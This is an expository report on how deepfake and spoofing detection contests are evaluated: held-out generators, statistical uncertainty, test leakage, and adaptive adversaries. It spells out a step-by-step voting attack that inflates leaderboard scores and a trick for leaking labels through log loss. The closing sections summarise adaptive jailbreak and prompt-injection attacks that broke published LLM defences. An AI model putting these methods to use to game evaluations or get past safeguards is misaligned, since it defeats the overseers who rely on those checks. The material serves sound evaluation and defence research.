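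New sources of genuine video mattered less on average. The published rows give a mean AUC of about 0.91 for the public sources and 0.87 for the held-out ones, although the paper gives 0.89 for both. Dashcam footage had the lowest mean, 0.78. The detector from the Politecnico di Milano scored 0.49 on it but above 0.9 on most other sources.

As in SAFE audio, the private set included the public one, so the headline scores combine results on public and held-out generators. The winning team, from the University of Naples, had an overall AUC of 0.93, but averaged 0.98 on the public generators and 0.89 on the held-out ones. The team from Milan did slightly better on the held-out generators, with 0.91. The held-out scores are the better guide to how a detector will perform on future generators.

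DeepID's organisers scored familiar and unfamiliar material separately, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Teams trained on invented identity cards. The final test gave a 30 per cent weight to more of these cards and a 70 per cent weight to 20,000 images based on real documents, which the organisers never released. The winner, Sunlight, scored 0.991 on the invented cards and 0.719 on the real documents. UAM-Biometrics had the best score on the real documents, 0.788, but came fourth because it scored only 0.712 on the invented cards. With these scores, it would have won only if the real documents had counted for more than about 82 per cent. Familiar material can therefore decide the winner even with a minority weight, if teams differ most on that material.

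### Counting generators instead of clips

The seven held-out generators supplied about 700 fakes. A standard formula that treats every clip as an independent observation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.02 around an AUC of 0.84. This formula is right for estimating how the detector would do on more clips from the same seven generators. Most users want to know how it would do on generators that are not in the test, and the sample size for that estimate is seven.

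The calculation then starts from the seven mean AUCs in the table. Their average is 0.84 and their standard deviation s is 0.086. With n = 7 generators, the 95 per cent interval is

0.84 ± t × s/√n = 0.84 ± 2.45 × 0.086/√7 = 0.84 ± 0.08

where t is the multiplier for so small a sample. (Some of the published means do not match the five teams' scores. Recalculating them from those scores gives 0.84 ± 0.07.) The interval runs from 0.76 to 0.92, about four times as wide as the one based on clips. More clips from the same generators would barely narrow it. To halve it, the organisers would need roughly four times as many generators.

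The same method gives a margin of error of about ±0.08 for the gap of 0.10 between the public and held-out generators. The data therefore support a real drop, but its size could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.18.

The wider interval is for the average score over many new generators, and the score on a single new generator varies much more. With the same standard deviation, the 95 per cent range for one new generator is 0.84 ± 0.22, or from about 0.62 to the maximum of 1. All of these figures assume that the seven generators resemble a random sample of those that people will use, but the organisers picked them partly for quality and availability.

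### Known and unknown attacks in ASVspoof

The ASVspoof contests have held out generators since 2015. They began as tests of defences for speaker verification systems, which check a caller's identity by voice, so the organisers call each method of faking speech an attack. *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) describes a test with ten attacks, five of which were absent from the training data. The system that did best on these unknown attacks had an equal error rate of 2 per cent on them, compared with 0.5 per cent on the known ones.

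Later editions made more of the test unfamiliar. In 2019 the training data contained six attacks, and the test used two of these and 11 new ones (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *ASVspoof 2019*). ASVspoof 5 used different attacks at each stage, with eight for training, eight for development and 16 for the final test. Seven of those 16 added changes designed to mislead a detector, a speaker verification system or both. The final test also used different speakers and was the only stage in which the organisers compressed some of the clips.

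Keeping attacks unknown has become harder because many detectors now start from a large model that others have trained on huge amounts of speech. That speech may include the recordings used to make the test. ASVspoof 5 therefore had a closed condition, in which teams could train only on the supplied data, and an open condition, which allowed outside data and models if they did not overlap with the test. The organisers ruled out models trained on Libri-Light, a popular speech collection, because it included speakers from the test.

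After the contest, Wang and colleagues asked the top five teams in the open condition to run the same detectors on other datasets, which few organisers do. Four teams agreed. On a sample of ASVspoof 5 data, their detectors had equal error rates (EERs) of 3.3 to 4.3 per cent. On data from the 2015, 2019 and 2021 contests, the EERs ranged from 10 to 27 per cent. On internet recordings of celebrities and politicians, one detector had an EER of 6.9 per cent and the others had EERs above 10 per cent.

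Detectors that coped with 16 new attacks did much worse on fakes up to nine years old. A likely reason is that ASVspoof 5 changed the attacks but took all its genuine speech from one collection of audiobooks, whereas the earlier contests used studio recordings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the series has repeatedly been criticised for relying on a single source, and recommend drawing test material from different domains. Holding out generators tests how well detectors handle new attacks, but gives little information about how they handle other shifts, such as a change in the source of genuine speech.

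The unknown attacks in a test set also become familiar over time. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that by November 2026, four commercial detectors had error rates of 0.38 to 0.79 per cent on the ASVspoof 5 test data.

### The organiser's guess about the future

A planned shift is still the organiser's guess about what will change. The next generator to cause problems may have nothing in common with the ones in the test, and organisers' predictions have not been very accurate.

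ESDD 2026, a contest in detecting fake environmental sounds such as alarms and gunshots, used different generators for training and testing in its first track. Both sets were of the same types, making sound from text or from other sound. *ESDD 2026* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the contest plan, reports that the stronger baseline detector had an equal error rate of 0.10 per cent on familiar generators and 13.20 per cent on new ones. The genuine sounds in the test also came from different collections, so the new generators may not account for the whole rise.

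The second track was a "black box". Competitors knew only that the fakes came from another type of generator, and 1 per cent of their development data came from the black-box set. The hidden type was video-to-audio, which makes a soundtrack to fit a video. Yin, Xiao and colleagues found in *Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2025) that error rates were generally lower than in the first track, although the organisers had expected the second to be harder. The best error rate was 0.25 per cent, compared with 0.30 per cent in the first track.

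Part of the explanation is that only one of the two video-to-audio models in the black-box test was new. *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge*, a later analysis by Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), shows that the other, DiffFoley, had also supplied the small training sample. The stronger baseline had an error rate of 2.97 per cent on DiffFoley and 17.01 per cent on FoleyCrafter, the new model. The sample's 1,083 fake clips may have been enough for the baseline to learn to detect DiffFoley, though DiffFoley may also have been easier to detect. Even on FoleyCrafter, the baseline did better than on TangoFlux, a new text-to-audio model in the first track, where its error rate was 19.00 per cent. The results did not support the organisers' assumption that a new type of generator would be harder to detect than a new model of a familiar type.

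Older speech generators can be harder to detect than newer ones. In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, MaryTTS, an old method that joins pieces of recorded speech, was the most difficult of the attacks that Wang and colleagues singled out. Two of the modern voice-cloning systems were the easiest. When outside data and models were allowed, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks in the test. How hard a generator is to detect depends on what the detector has learned, so an organiser who adds only the latest generators may miss a serious weakness.

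Organisers can also guess wrong about how audio will be processed. ASVspoof 2019 simulated replay attacks, in which somebody plays a recording of the victim to a microphone. Nautsch and colleagues found that detectors did substantially worse on real replays, probably because those contained background noise. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied simulated compression, noise and reverberation to both real and fake speech in their contest, but they warn in *RADAR Challenge 2026* that social media and messaging platforms may process audio in ways that are difficult to reproduce.

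RADAR's organisers changed the languages, generators and processing together between the development and final phases. The team that led the development phase fell to second place as its equal error rate rose from 1.27 to 5.67 per cent, while the tenth-placed team moved up to third as its rate fell from 16.03 to 8.04 per cent. A combined change may be closer to what happens in practice, and organisers do not have to guess which factor matters most. But nobody can tell from the published scores which of the changes hurt one team or helped the other.

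The DASH team's result in SAFE video is the best reply to the objection. The team, from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, used synthetic training videos from a single generator, Wan 2.2, and still achieved an AUC of 0.88 across all 13 generators. Like other leading teams, it also passed genuine videos through an autoencoder. Each reconstruction shows the same scene as the original but carries the traces of a neural decoder, so the detector has to learn those traces instead of the subject matter. If most generators leave similar traces, the organiser's choice of generators matters less, because success on one group of new generators is evidence of how a detector will perform on the next.

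The detailed results support a weaker version of this argument. DASH averaged 0.95 on the public generators, which included an earlier version of Wan, and 0.81 on the held-out generators. Its held-out results were near-perfect on Runway and PhysicalAI but only 0.62 on Video-01 and Hunyuan-Avatar. What DASH learned from one generator carried over to most of the others, but the team could not have known in advance which would be the exceptions. The Milan team trained on more than 45 generators and scored 0.96 on Video-01 and 0.95 on Hunyuan-Avatar. Its wider training data may explain the difference, although its detector also had a different design.

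A detector that relies on decoder traces is also vulnerable to changes in genuine media. Wang and colleagues point out that neural codecs and speech enhancement can leave traces in real recordings that resemble those in fakes. If phones and video platforms widely adopt these tools, the detector could start flagging ordinary recordings even if the generators stay the same. To test for this, an organiser would have to run genuine clips through such tools as well as hold out generators.

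## Test leakage: how information about the test reaches competitors

Competitors can undo a planned distribution shift if information about the test leaks to them. Leakage can raise a system's score without making the system better on new material, and it does not always involve cheating.

### Four routes

In the crudest form of leakage, competitors obtain the test items and their answers. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Kaggle disqualified the winners of a $10,000 contest, who had scraped a pet adoption website to obtain the test data. Test items can also get into training data by accident, for example when a team downloads a large collection of web video that includes some of the organiser's clips, or when a language model's training text includes a published benchmark.

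Information about the test also leaks through repeated scores, and this is the route that leads to adaptive overfitting. The scores reveal information about the answers even if the test items never leave the organiser's machine.

Artefacts can also reveal labels, like the differences in JPEG quality in the DeepID training images. File headers can reveal them too, but can also contain legitimate evidence. For this reason, Guan and colleagues ran NIST's image task under two conditions, one in which systems could use only the pixels and one in which they could also read the header and other metadata.

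Finally, an organiser may compete in its own contest. According to Meta AI, Facebook's researchers entered the Deepfake Detection Challenge, though they were ineligible for prizes and their final entry failed because of run-time problems. Even if an organiser's team never sees a test clip, it may know which generators its colleagues used or how they blended the faces.

A second hidden test set is the usual safeguard, but it doesn't expose every kind of leakage.

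| Route | Would new items made in the same way expose it? |
|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | Yes, because the system has not seen the new items |
| Repeated scores | Yes, if nobody has received scores on the new items |
| Artefacts that give labels away | No, because the new items have the same artefacts |
| An organiser who competes | Only in part, because knowing how the test was made still helps |

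### How far luck can carry submissions fixed in advance

Suppose that competitors write down k submissions before they see any scores, and the organiser then measures the accuracy of each one on n test items. Some will do better than they deserve by luck. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result: the chance that at least one of the k scores differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

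ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

The Deepfake Detection Challenge received 35,109 submissions and had 4,000 clips in its public test. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives ε = 0.042. If all the submissions had been fixed in advance, there would be a 95 per cent chance that every public accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The margin for a single submission is 2.1 points, and it only doubles for 35,109 submissions because k is inside a logarithm.

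The calculation is slightly too favorable to the real contest. It treats the clips as independent, but they showed only 214 actors. It also assumes scores between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, whereas the contest used log loss, which has no upper limit.

A more serious problem is that competitors don't fix their submissions in advance. The formula adds up the risk of a lucky score over a list of k submissions. If a team uses each score to decide what to submit next, the list has to include every submission the team might have made after any possible series of scores. Suppose a team learns only whether each of 400 submissions got more or less than half the answers right. There are 2^400 possible series of results, and each could lead to a different final submission. With k = 2^400, the margin for 4,000 items is 19 points, so the formula can no longer rule out that a system with a public accuracy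 of 69 per cent is guessing.

### Reaching 60 per cent by guessing

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this weakness. A slightly stronger version, which doesn't require the competitor to look at the test items, works as follows on a public test of 4,000.

1. Submit 400 lists of random answers and record the scores.
2. Whenever a list scores below half, swap every answer in it, so that "fake" becomes "genuine" and vice versa.
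3. For each item, take the majority vote of the 400 lists and submit the result.

A random list gets about 2,000 answers right, with a standard deviation of 32. A list with 1,970 right answers has 2,030 after the swap. Swapping raises the average across all the lists to about 2,025, or 50.6 per cent.

That advantage is tiny, but voting combines it across all 400 lists. On any one item, an average of 202.5 lists now have the right answer, with a standard deviation of 10, so the vote is right about 60 per cent of the time. In general, with k lists and n public items, the public accuracy is approximately Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On fresh data the final submission still scores 50 per cent, because the public scores contained no information about other items.

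Picking the luckiest of the 400 lists would give only about 52 per cent. Blum and Hardt's published version of the attack discards the lists that score below half instead of swapping their answers, and would give about 57 per cent here. The formula holds for the first 400 submissions, which are fixed in advance. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, and its public accuracy is 10 points too high, compared with the formula's limit of 3.5 points for 401 fixed submissions.

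Keeping the test items secret does not prevent this attack. If competitors have to submit programs, a program can compute a random-looking answer from the contents of each file. Light rounding of the scores doesn't prevent it either. Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works when scores have errors of up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which introduces much smaller errors. Submission caps slow the attack down. At the three a day that SAFE video allowed, 401 submissions would take more than four months. *(Not) Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a slide deck on the same kind of attack, suggests that work on preventing it could help with testing automatic threat recognition algorithms.

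Log loss can reveal labels even faster. Suppose a competitor gives three items probabilities of 0.9, 0.9878 and 0.99985 of being fake, and gives every other item 0.5. If the first item is genuine, the total penalty is about 2.2 higher than if it is fake. The difference is about 4.4 for the second item and 8.8 for the third. Each of the eight possible combinations of labels therefore produces a different total. Averaged over 4,000 items, these totals are at least 0.0005 apart, so a leaderboard with five decimal places would reveal all three labels from one submission.

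*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on items for which they have never received scores. The SAFE contests did not follow this rule, because their private sets contained the public items.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's proposed remedy is the Ladder, a leaderboard that reveals less about the test. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point. If a submission beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the team learns only that the new submission was not clearly better.

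This withholds most of the information the voting attack needs. Among 400 random lists, only six or seven on average will beat every list before them, even with no required margin, and the attacker learns nothing useful about the rest. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public items, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, but the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of the random submissions.

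The proof of the Ladder's guarantee works by counting possible score histories. With a one-point margin, a team's best score can improve at most about 100 times, so there are far fewer histories than on an ordinary leaderboard. The worst-case error grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n, whereas the attack can make the error of an ordinary leaderboard grow with √(k/n). But the guarantee is weak for contests of normal size. With 400 submissions and 4,000 items, the theorem's 95 per cent error limit is at least 20 points whatever the margin. The simulation is better evidence that the Ladder works, though only against that attack.

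Blum and Hardt also give a version for organisers who don't know what margin to choose. It compares the new submission with the old one item by item, and shows the new score only if the improvement is more than one standard error. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest in predicting photo quality. The resulting ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant.

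This protection limits what honest teams can learn from their scores. A team whose score doesn't change can't tell whether its new detector is slightly worse or completely broken. Teams in the SAFE audio contest, by contrast, had detailed feedback to work from. An organiser who wants better detectors as well as an accurate ranking may reasonably give detailed feedback on one set of items and rank the teams on another.

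The Ladder also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a new attack that exposes a weakness in earlier algorithms, and an improved algorithm.

### The reusable holdout

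*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses the wider problem of an analyst who reuses the same held-back data many times. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of a company that repeatedly tests product improvements on one benchmark before release.

The Thresholdout algorithm compares a system's score on the training data with its score on the held-back data. Suppose the threshold for the gap is 4 points and a detector gets 80 per cent of the training items right. If it gets 78 per cent right on the held-back items, the algorithm returns 80, which the analyst already knew. If it gets only 65 per cent right, the algorithm returns 65 plus a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores. It also adds random noise to the threshold so that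 the analyst can't locate it exactly.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means replacing any one held-back item would hardly change the probability of any answer. So the analyst can't learn much about particular items, whatever they ask next. The number of questions can be exponential in the number of held-back items, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of items.

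Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-back items, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss. The simulated analyst kept measurements that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. With ordinary reuse of the held-back data, the classifier appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. When the analyst used Thresholdout to check the correlations, this overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements were related to the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

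The settings in these experiments were looser than the proof requires. The theorem would require about 1.6 million held-back items to guarantee answers to 400 questions within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence, even with a budget of one. As with the Ladder, the theory gives a good reason to limit feedback, but it doesn't provide a usable error margin for a contest with a few thousand clips.

Thresholdout also works poorly when a test deliberately includes distribution shift. If the test contains new generators, nearly every honestly built detector will do worse on it than on the training data, and each query will use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that another estimate can replace the training score. An organiser could release a practice set with a similar shift and use scores on that, but this would reveal a good deal about the shift to competitors.

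### How much overfitting happens in practice

The attack shows what a determined competitor could do. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually splits a test at random into a public and a private part, so the amount by which a public score exceeds the private score is a reasonable measure of adaptive overfitting.

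The study found little overfitting. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and was about as likely to favour the public score as the private one. The five contests with larger differences all had very small test sets, too few independent items or a split that was not random. One contest had over 35,000 submissions, about as many as the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and showed no sign of overfitting even among the top tenth of entries. However, it had about 249,000 public test items, compared with 4,000 in the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

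There were hints of a small effect. In the four largest contests, the gaps were harder to explain by chance for top submissions than for teams' first submissions, as one would expect if leaderboard feedback had shaped the top ones. The largest effects were around one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. A large number of files may not be enough, since one of their outliers had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

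*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reaches a similar conclusion about benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. On its new photographs, models scored 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. Adaptive overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning on the same test, but they lost less than older models. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2. On average, each extra point on the old test came with 1.1 extra points on the new one. Scores also returned almost to their original levels when the researchers used only the easiest new photographs, so slightly harder images probably caused the drops.

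Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes so mild because competitors may use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

This evidence is reassuring about ordinary competitors, and it fits the Deepfake Detection Challenge, where two leading models did better on new clips made for the challenge than on the public test. It is less reassuring about people who want to inflate a score, because Kaggle awards prizes on private-set scores and a team there gains little from a false public one. A company that wants to advertise its place on a public leaderboard has more reason to inflate its score. The Kaggle results also concern only repeated scoring, and comparing scores across a random split can't reveal an artefact present in both parts.

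### NIST's separate data team and released tests

Guan's *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)* describes how, under DARPA's MediFor programme, NIST kept the team that generated the test data independent of the teams building detectors, partly to prevent bias in the data and the evaluation. Data teams from the University of Colorado Denver and the company PAR Government contributed, and special software logged the edits. The log gave NIST reliable answers without involving anyone who had entered a detector.

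The 11 funded teams packaged their detectors in containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs, and submitted them to run on DARPA's computers. For OpenMFC, NIST instead released the test items to widen entry, and 59 participants registered for the 2020–2021 round.

NIST also reused old test data in that round. The main image task had 16,029 images from NIST's 2019 evaluation, MFC19, and NIST had already released the answers. Competitors could therefore train on the test, and Guan and colleagues report that one team raised its AUC from 0.81 to 0.99 by doing so.

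| System | Trained on MFC19? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in DARPA's 2019 evaluation | No | 0.866 |
| Team1, a former DARPA team | No | 0.81 |
| Team2, a public participant | No | 0.62 |
| Team1, after NIST released the answers | Yes | 0.99 |

Team1's detector had an AUC of 0.81, meaning that in 19 of 100 pairs of one manipulated and one genuine image, it rated the genuine image as more likely to be manipulated. After training on MFC19, it made this mistake in only 1 of 100 pairs, which would make it far better than the best system from a four-year research programme.

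NIST could have measured how much of the gain came from better training material and how much from memorization by training the detector on half the images and testing it on the other half, with all versions of each original photograph kept in the same half. The best AUC in NIST's 2020 evaluation, which used newer and probably harder images, was about 0.8. This suggests that 0.99 was not a realistic estimate for new material, but the published results do not show whether any system in that evaluation had been trained on MFC19.

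NIST was more careful about what it released for a later task, detecting messages hidden in images. It wrote one guide to the data for participants and a fuller one for evaluators, which described the software used to hide the messages. NIST withheld those details until after the evaluation so that teams could not train only on those programs.

### A 24-hour test and a second hidden set

Hopf and colleagues also released test images in the NTIRE 2026 deepfake contest, but only 24 hours before the deadline, to leave little time to exploit them. Participants received the 1,000 public test images without labels and were allowed one submission each, so a team could not tune its detector to the leaderboard. The organisers also kept the earlier validation set to 100 images, so that a team that labelled them by hand would gain little extra training data.

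Competitors could still label images by hand during the final phase. At ten seconds an image, one person could label 1,000 in less than three hours, although people may not be able to recognise good fakes. Hopf and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hand-labelling, so they collected the leading teams' code and trained models and ran them on another 1,000 images that no competitor had seen. The scores on this private set decided these teams' ranking.

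| Final place | Team | Public AUC | Private AUC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.005 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.008 |
| 3 | AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.054 |
| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 | 0.025 |
| 5 | acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| 6 | Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 | 0.050 |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 | 0.080 |

AntInternational would have won on the public set but came third on the private one, while the other six teams stayed in the same order. The standard error for an AUC of about 0.9 on 1,000 images is roughly 0.01, so the first two teams' drops in AUC from the public set to the private one could easily be chance, but AntInternational's could not.

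AntInternational could have got this result without training on the test. The private set also included another method of making fakes and two more kinds of image damage, and its detector may have coped less well with the new material. Hopf and colleagues saw no major changes in the ranking and did not suspect any team of tuning its model on the test images. Using the private set did rule out leakage from the public images as a source of the top seven's final scores. To find out whether leakage had raised the public scores, Hopf and colleagues would have needed some private images made exactly as the public ones were.

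### The dispute over outside training data

Rules on outside data can also decide who wins. The Deepfake Detection Challenge let teams train on outside data if the data were free for everyone to use and the team posted access to them on the contest forum before the deadline. Facebook applied a further condition after the contest, and the apparent winner was disqualified (Synced, *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner*).

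The team All Faces Are Real led the preliminary standings. It had collected faces from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use, and from a public set of Flickr portraits. Facebook ruled that the top two teams had used outside data that the rules did not allow. According to All Faces Are Real, Facebook and Kaggle agreed that the team had met the rule on external data, but said it had broken a separate rule on the documentation that winners had to provide. Facebook asked the team for permission from the people in the images, but the team could not identify them. The team lost its claim to the $500,000 first prize and appeared seventh in the final list.

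Facebook's stated objection was about the rights of third parties, but the data also created a risk of leakage. Half of the private test consisted of videos from the internet, so any team that collected YouTube videos might have unknowingly trained on some of the test clips, even with permission from everyone in them. An organiser can guard against this by comparing the declared training data with the private test. ASVspoof 5 took a similar precaution when it ruled out models trained on a speech collection that shared speakers with its test.

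Such checks are only possible if teams declare their data and know beforehand what the rules permit. Selim Seferbekov, the eventual winner, asked during the contest about using YouTube videos, and Synced reports that he got no answer for three months. Under the rules of a later deepfake contest, published on its *Challenge Details* page, competitors may use outside data only if the data are public. This one-line rule is easier to follow, but public data can still overlap with a test that the organiser has collected from the internet.

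## Adaptive adversaries: attacks designed after the defence is known

Even a competition with varied data and no leaks can overstate how well a defence will hold up against an adaptive adversary, because the attacks in its test usually predate the defence and so weren't designed to beat it. The ImageCLEF team whose detector lost accuracy on participants' fakes also made its own fakes. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* reports that ordinary processing got only 8 per cent of these past one of the detectors the team was testing, but 97 per cent got past when the team used direct access to that detector to calculate small changes to the pixels.

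### What makes an attack adaptive

Detectors also fail on material that wasn't designed to fool them. In the NTIRE contest run by Hopf and colleagues, the organisers damaged images in ways that competitors did not know about, but they would have applied the same damage whichever detectors were entered. Natural distribution shift doesn't involve an opponent either. For example, a new video generator may leave unfamiliar traces even if its developers never tested it against a detector.

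An attack copied from an earlier paper is a less obvious case, because someone designed it to fool a classifier, though not the one being tested. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition* describes a 2025 contest in which entrants had to detect altered face images or recognise faces despite the alterations. The organisers made the images with ten attack methods. The results show how well a system handles those ten methods, but not what would happen if someone spent a week attacking that system. The laundering in the SAFE audio contest was also fixed in advance.

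### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's knowledge, access, permitted changes and budget. For a contest, it must also specify whether the attacker or the defender moves last.

Besides knowing the defence's design and the data behind it, an attacker may have some access to the system itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model and can calculate how each change to the input would affect the output. With black-box access to scores, the attacker can submit inputs and see how confident the model is in each possible answer. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final answer.

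Contests limit what an attacker can change so that the attack stays relevant. A forger could otherwise defeat any deepfake detector by submitting a black square, so contests require the image to stay close to the original or keep looking like the person. The ImageCLEF team limited itself to changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker targeting an AI agent may be able to change only one email or web page that the agent will read.

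The attacker's budget includes queries, computing time, money and people. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a large budget because they want to know whether a defence works at all. Someone protecting a low-value target might reasonably ask instead how large a budget an attacker would need to break the defence.

Who moves first can matter as much as the rest of the setup. Suppose a company can install detector X or detector Y, and a forger can use one of two methods.

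| | Forger uses method 1 | Forger uses method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector X | Catches 90% | Catches 40% |
| Detector Y | Catches 50% | Catches 80% |

If the company commits first, the forger will answer X with method 2 and Y with method 1, so the company's best choice is Y, which catches 50 per cent. If the forger commits first, the company will answer method 1 with X and method 2 with Y, so the forger's best choice is method 2, and the company catches 80 per cent. With the same detectors and methods, the company catches 30 percentage points more when it moves last.

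### Why a fixed set of attacks gives only an upper bound

A contest that tested the two detectors on equal numbers of fakes from each method would score both at 65 per cent. If a forger knew which detector the company had installed, X would catch only 40 per cent of the fakes and Y only 50 per cent.

This holds in general. Let s(D, a) be the share of attacked items that defence D handles correctly when the attacker uses attack a. Let F be the fixed set of attacks in the test, and let A be all the attacks that the threat model allows. If every attack in F is also in A, then

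min s(D, a) over A ≤ min s(D, a) over F ≤ average s(D, a) over F

The left side is the score against an attacker who chooses the best attack for this defence, and the right side is the score that most competitions publish. The published score is therefore an upper bound on the score against that attacker. If the metric is attack success rate, the inequality is reversed and a fixed test gives a lower bound.

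To apply this to a real attacker, one has to accept three premises:

1. The attacker can use every attack in the fixed test.
2. The attacker can also use attacks that are not in the test.
3. The attacker can find out which attack works best against this defence.

Premise 1 can be false. If the organiser's attacks required white-box access and real attackers won't have it, the test may be harder than deployment. Premise 2 is hard to deny, and it explains why the gap can be large, although the inequality doesn't show how large it is. Premise 3 is the disputed one. Without it, the inequality still holds, but it describes an ideal attacker. A forger who knows nothing about the detector and picks a method at random would face the average score, 65 per cent in the example.

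Adaptive attackers may not find the best attack, so a test with them also gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness, though usually a tighter one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust.

### How much attackers need to know

Computer security traditionally assumes that designs leak, so a defence should hold up even if the attacker knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues trace this rule to Auguste Kerckhoffs's work on military ciphers in 1883. The usual objection is that full knowledge is unrealistic, because a platform doesn't publish its detector and a forger can't calculate pixel changes for a model they have never seen. The rule is especially relevant to deepfake contests when winners publish their models.

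In practice, attackers can do a lot without full knowledge of the defence. One method is transfer, in which they build the attack against models they have and hope it works on the target. The ImageCLEF team calculated its changes against 12 detectors, then tried the images on five other groups of detectors that it had held back. Between 89 and 100 per cent of the images got past each group. In the official results, the images evaded the organisers' detectors 90 per cent of the time and the participants' detectors 58 per cent of the time.

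The official figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because they include no comparison with the same images before the attack. Some participants' detectors missed most fakes of every kind, and two other teams' images also evaded the participants' detectors 56 and 57 per cent of the time. The team itself found that its changes lost effectiveness when a detector cropped the picture to the face before analysing it. An attack can therefore be much less effective when the attacker doesn't know how the detector prepares its input.

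The other way is to query the target and learn from its answers. Nasr and colleagues give a rare measurement of how much knowing the defence helps such an attack. They attacked MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a different instruction to check whether outside text is controlling its actions. An automated attack that could query the system but knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76 per cent of cases. Full knowledge of the published method and code raised this to 95 per cent, so most of the attack's success did not depend on that knowledge.

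This reply also has limits. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that screen an agent's input, they gave the attack access to each filter's confidence score, which a commercial product may hide. An operator can also restrict queries or block suspicious accounts. The objection is therefore strongest against white-box tests of a system that outsiders can't query, and weak against tests of a public chatbot or a detector that anyone can download.

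### From image classifiers to language models

Adaptive evaluation grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Their evidence includes a 2020 paper by Florian Tramèr and others, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. That year, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid applied the same approach to deepfakes in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial images for testing detectors, cites Carlini and Farid's paper and several later ones on the same problem.

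Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models then lost much of this experience. Many tested defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. This was partly because automated attacks were slower and less dependable for text than for images. A program that uses little compute can find a strong attack on images more reliably than a person can, but skilled people often did better than programs on text.

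### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences. Some targeted jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model gives harmful help. The others targeted prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads while working for another person. The defences added protective instructions, trained the model on known attacks, filtered inputs or outputs, or ran a secret check.

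For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and refined it over many rounds, using the defended system's responses. Originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had reported a rate of 2 per cent, and the adaptive attack reached 96 per cent. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, the attack succeeded every time.

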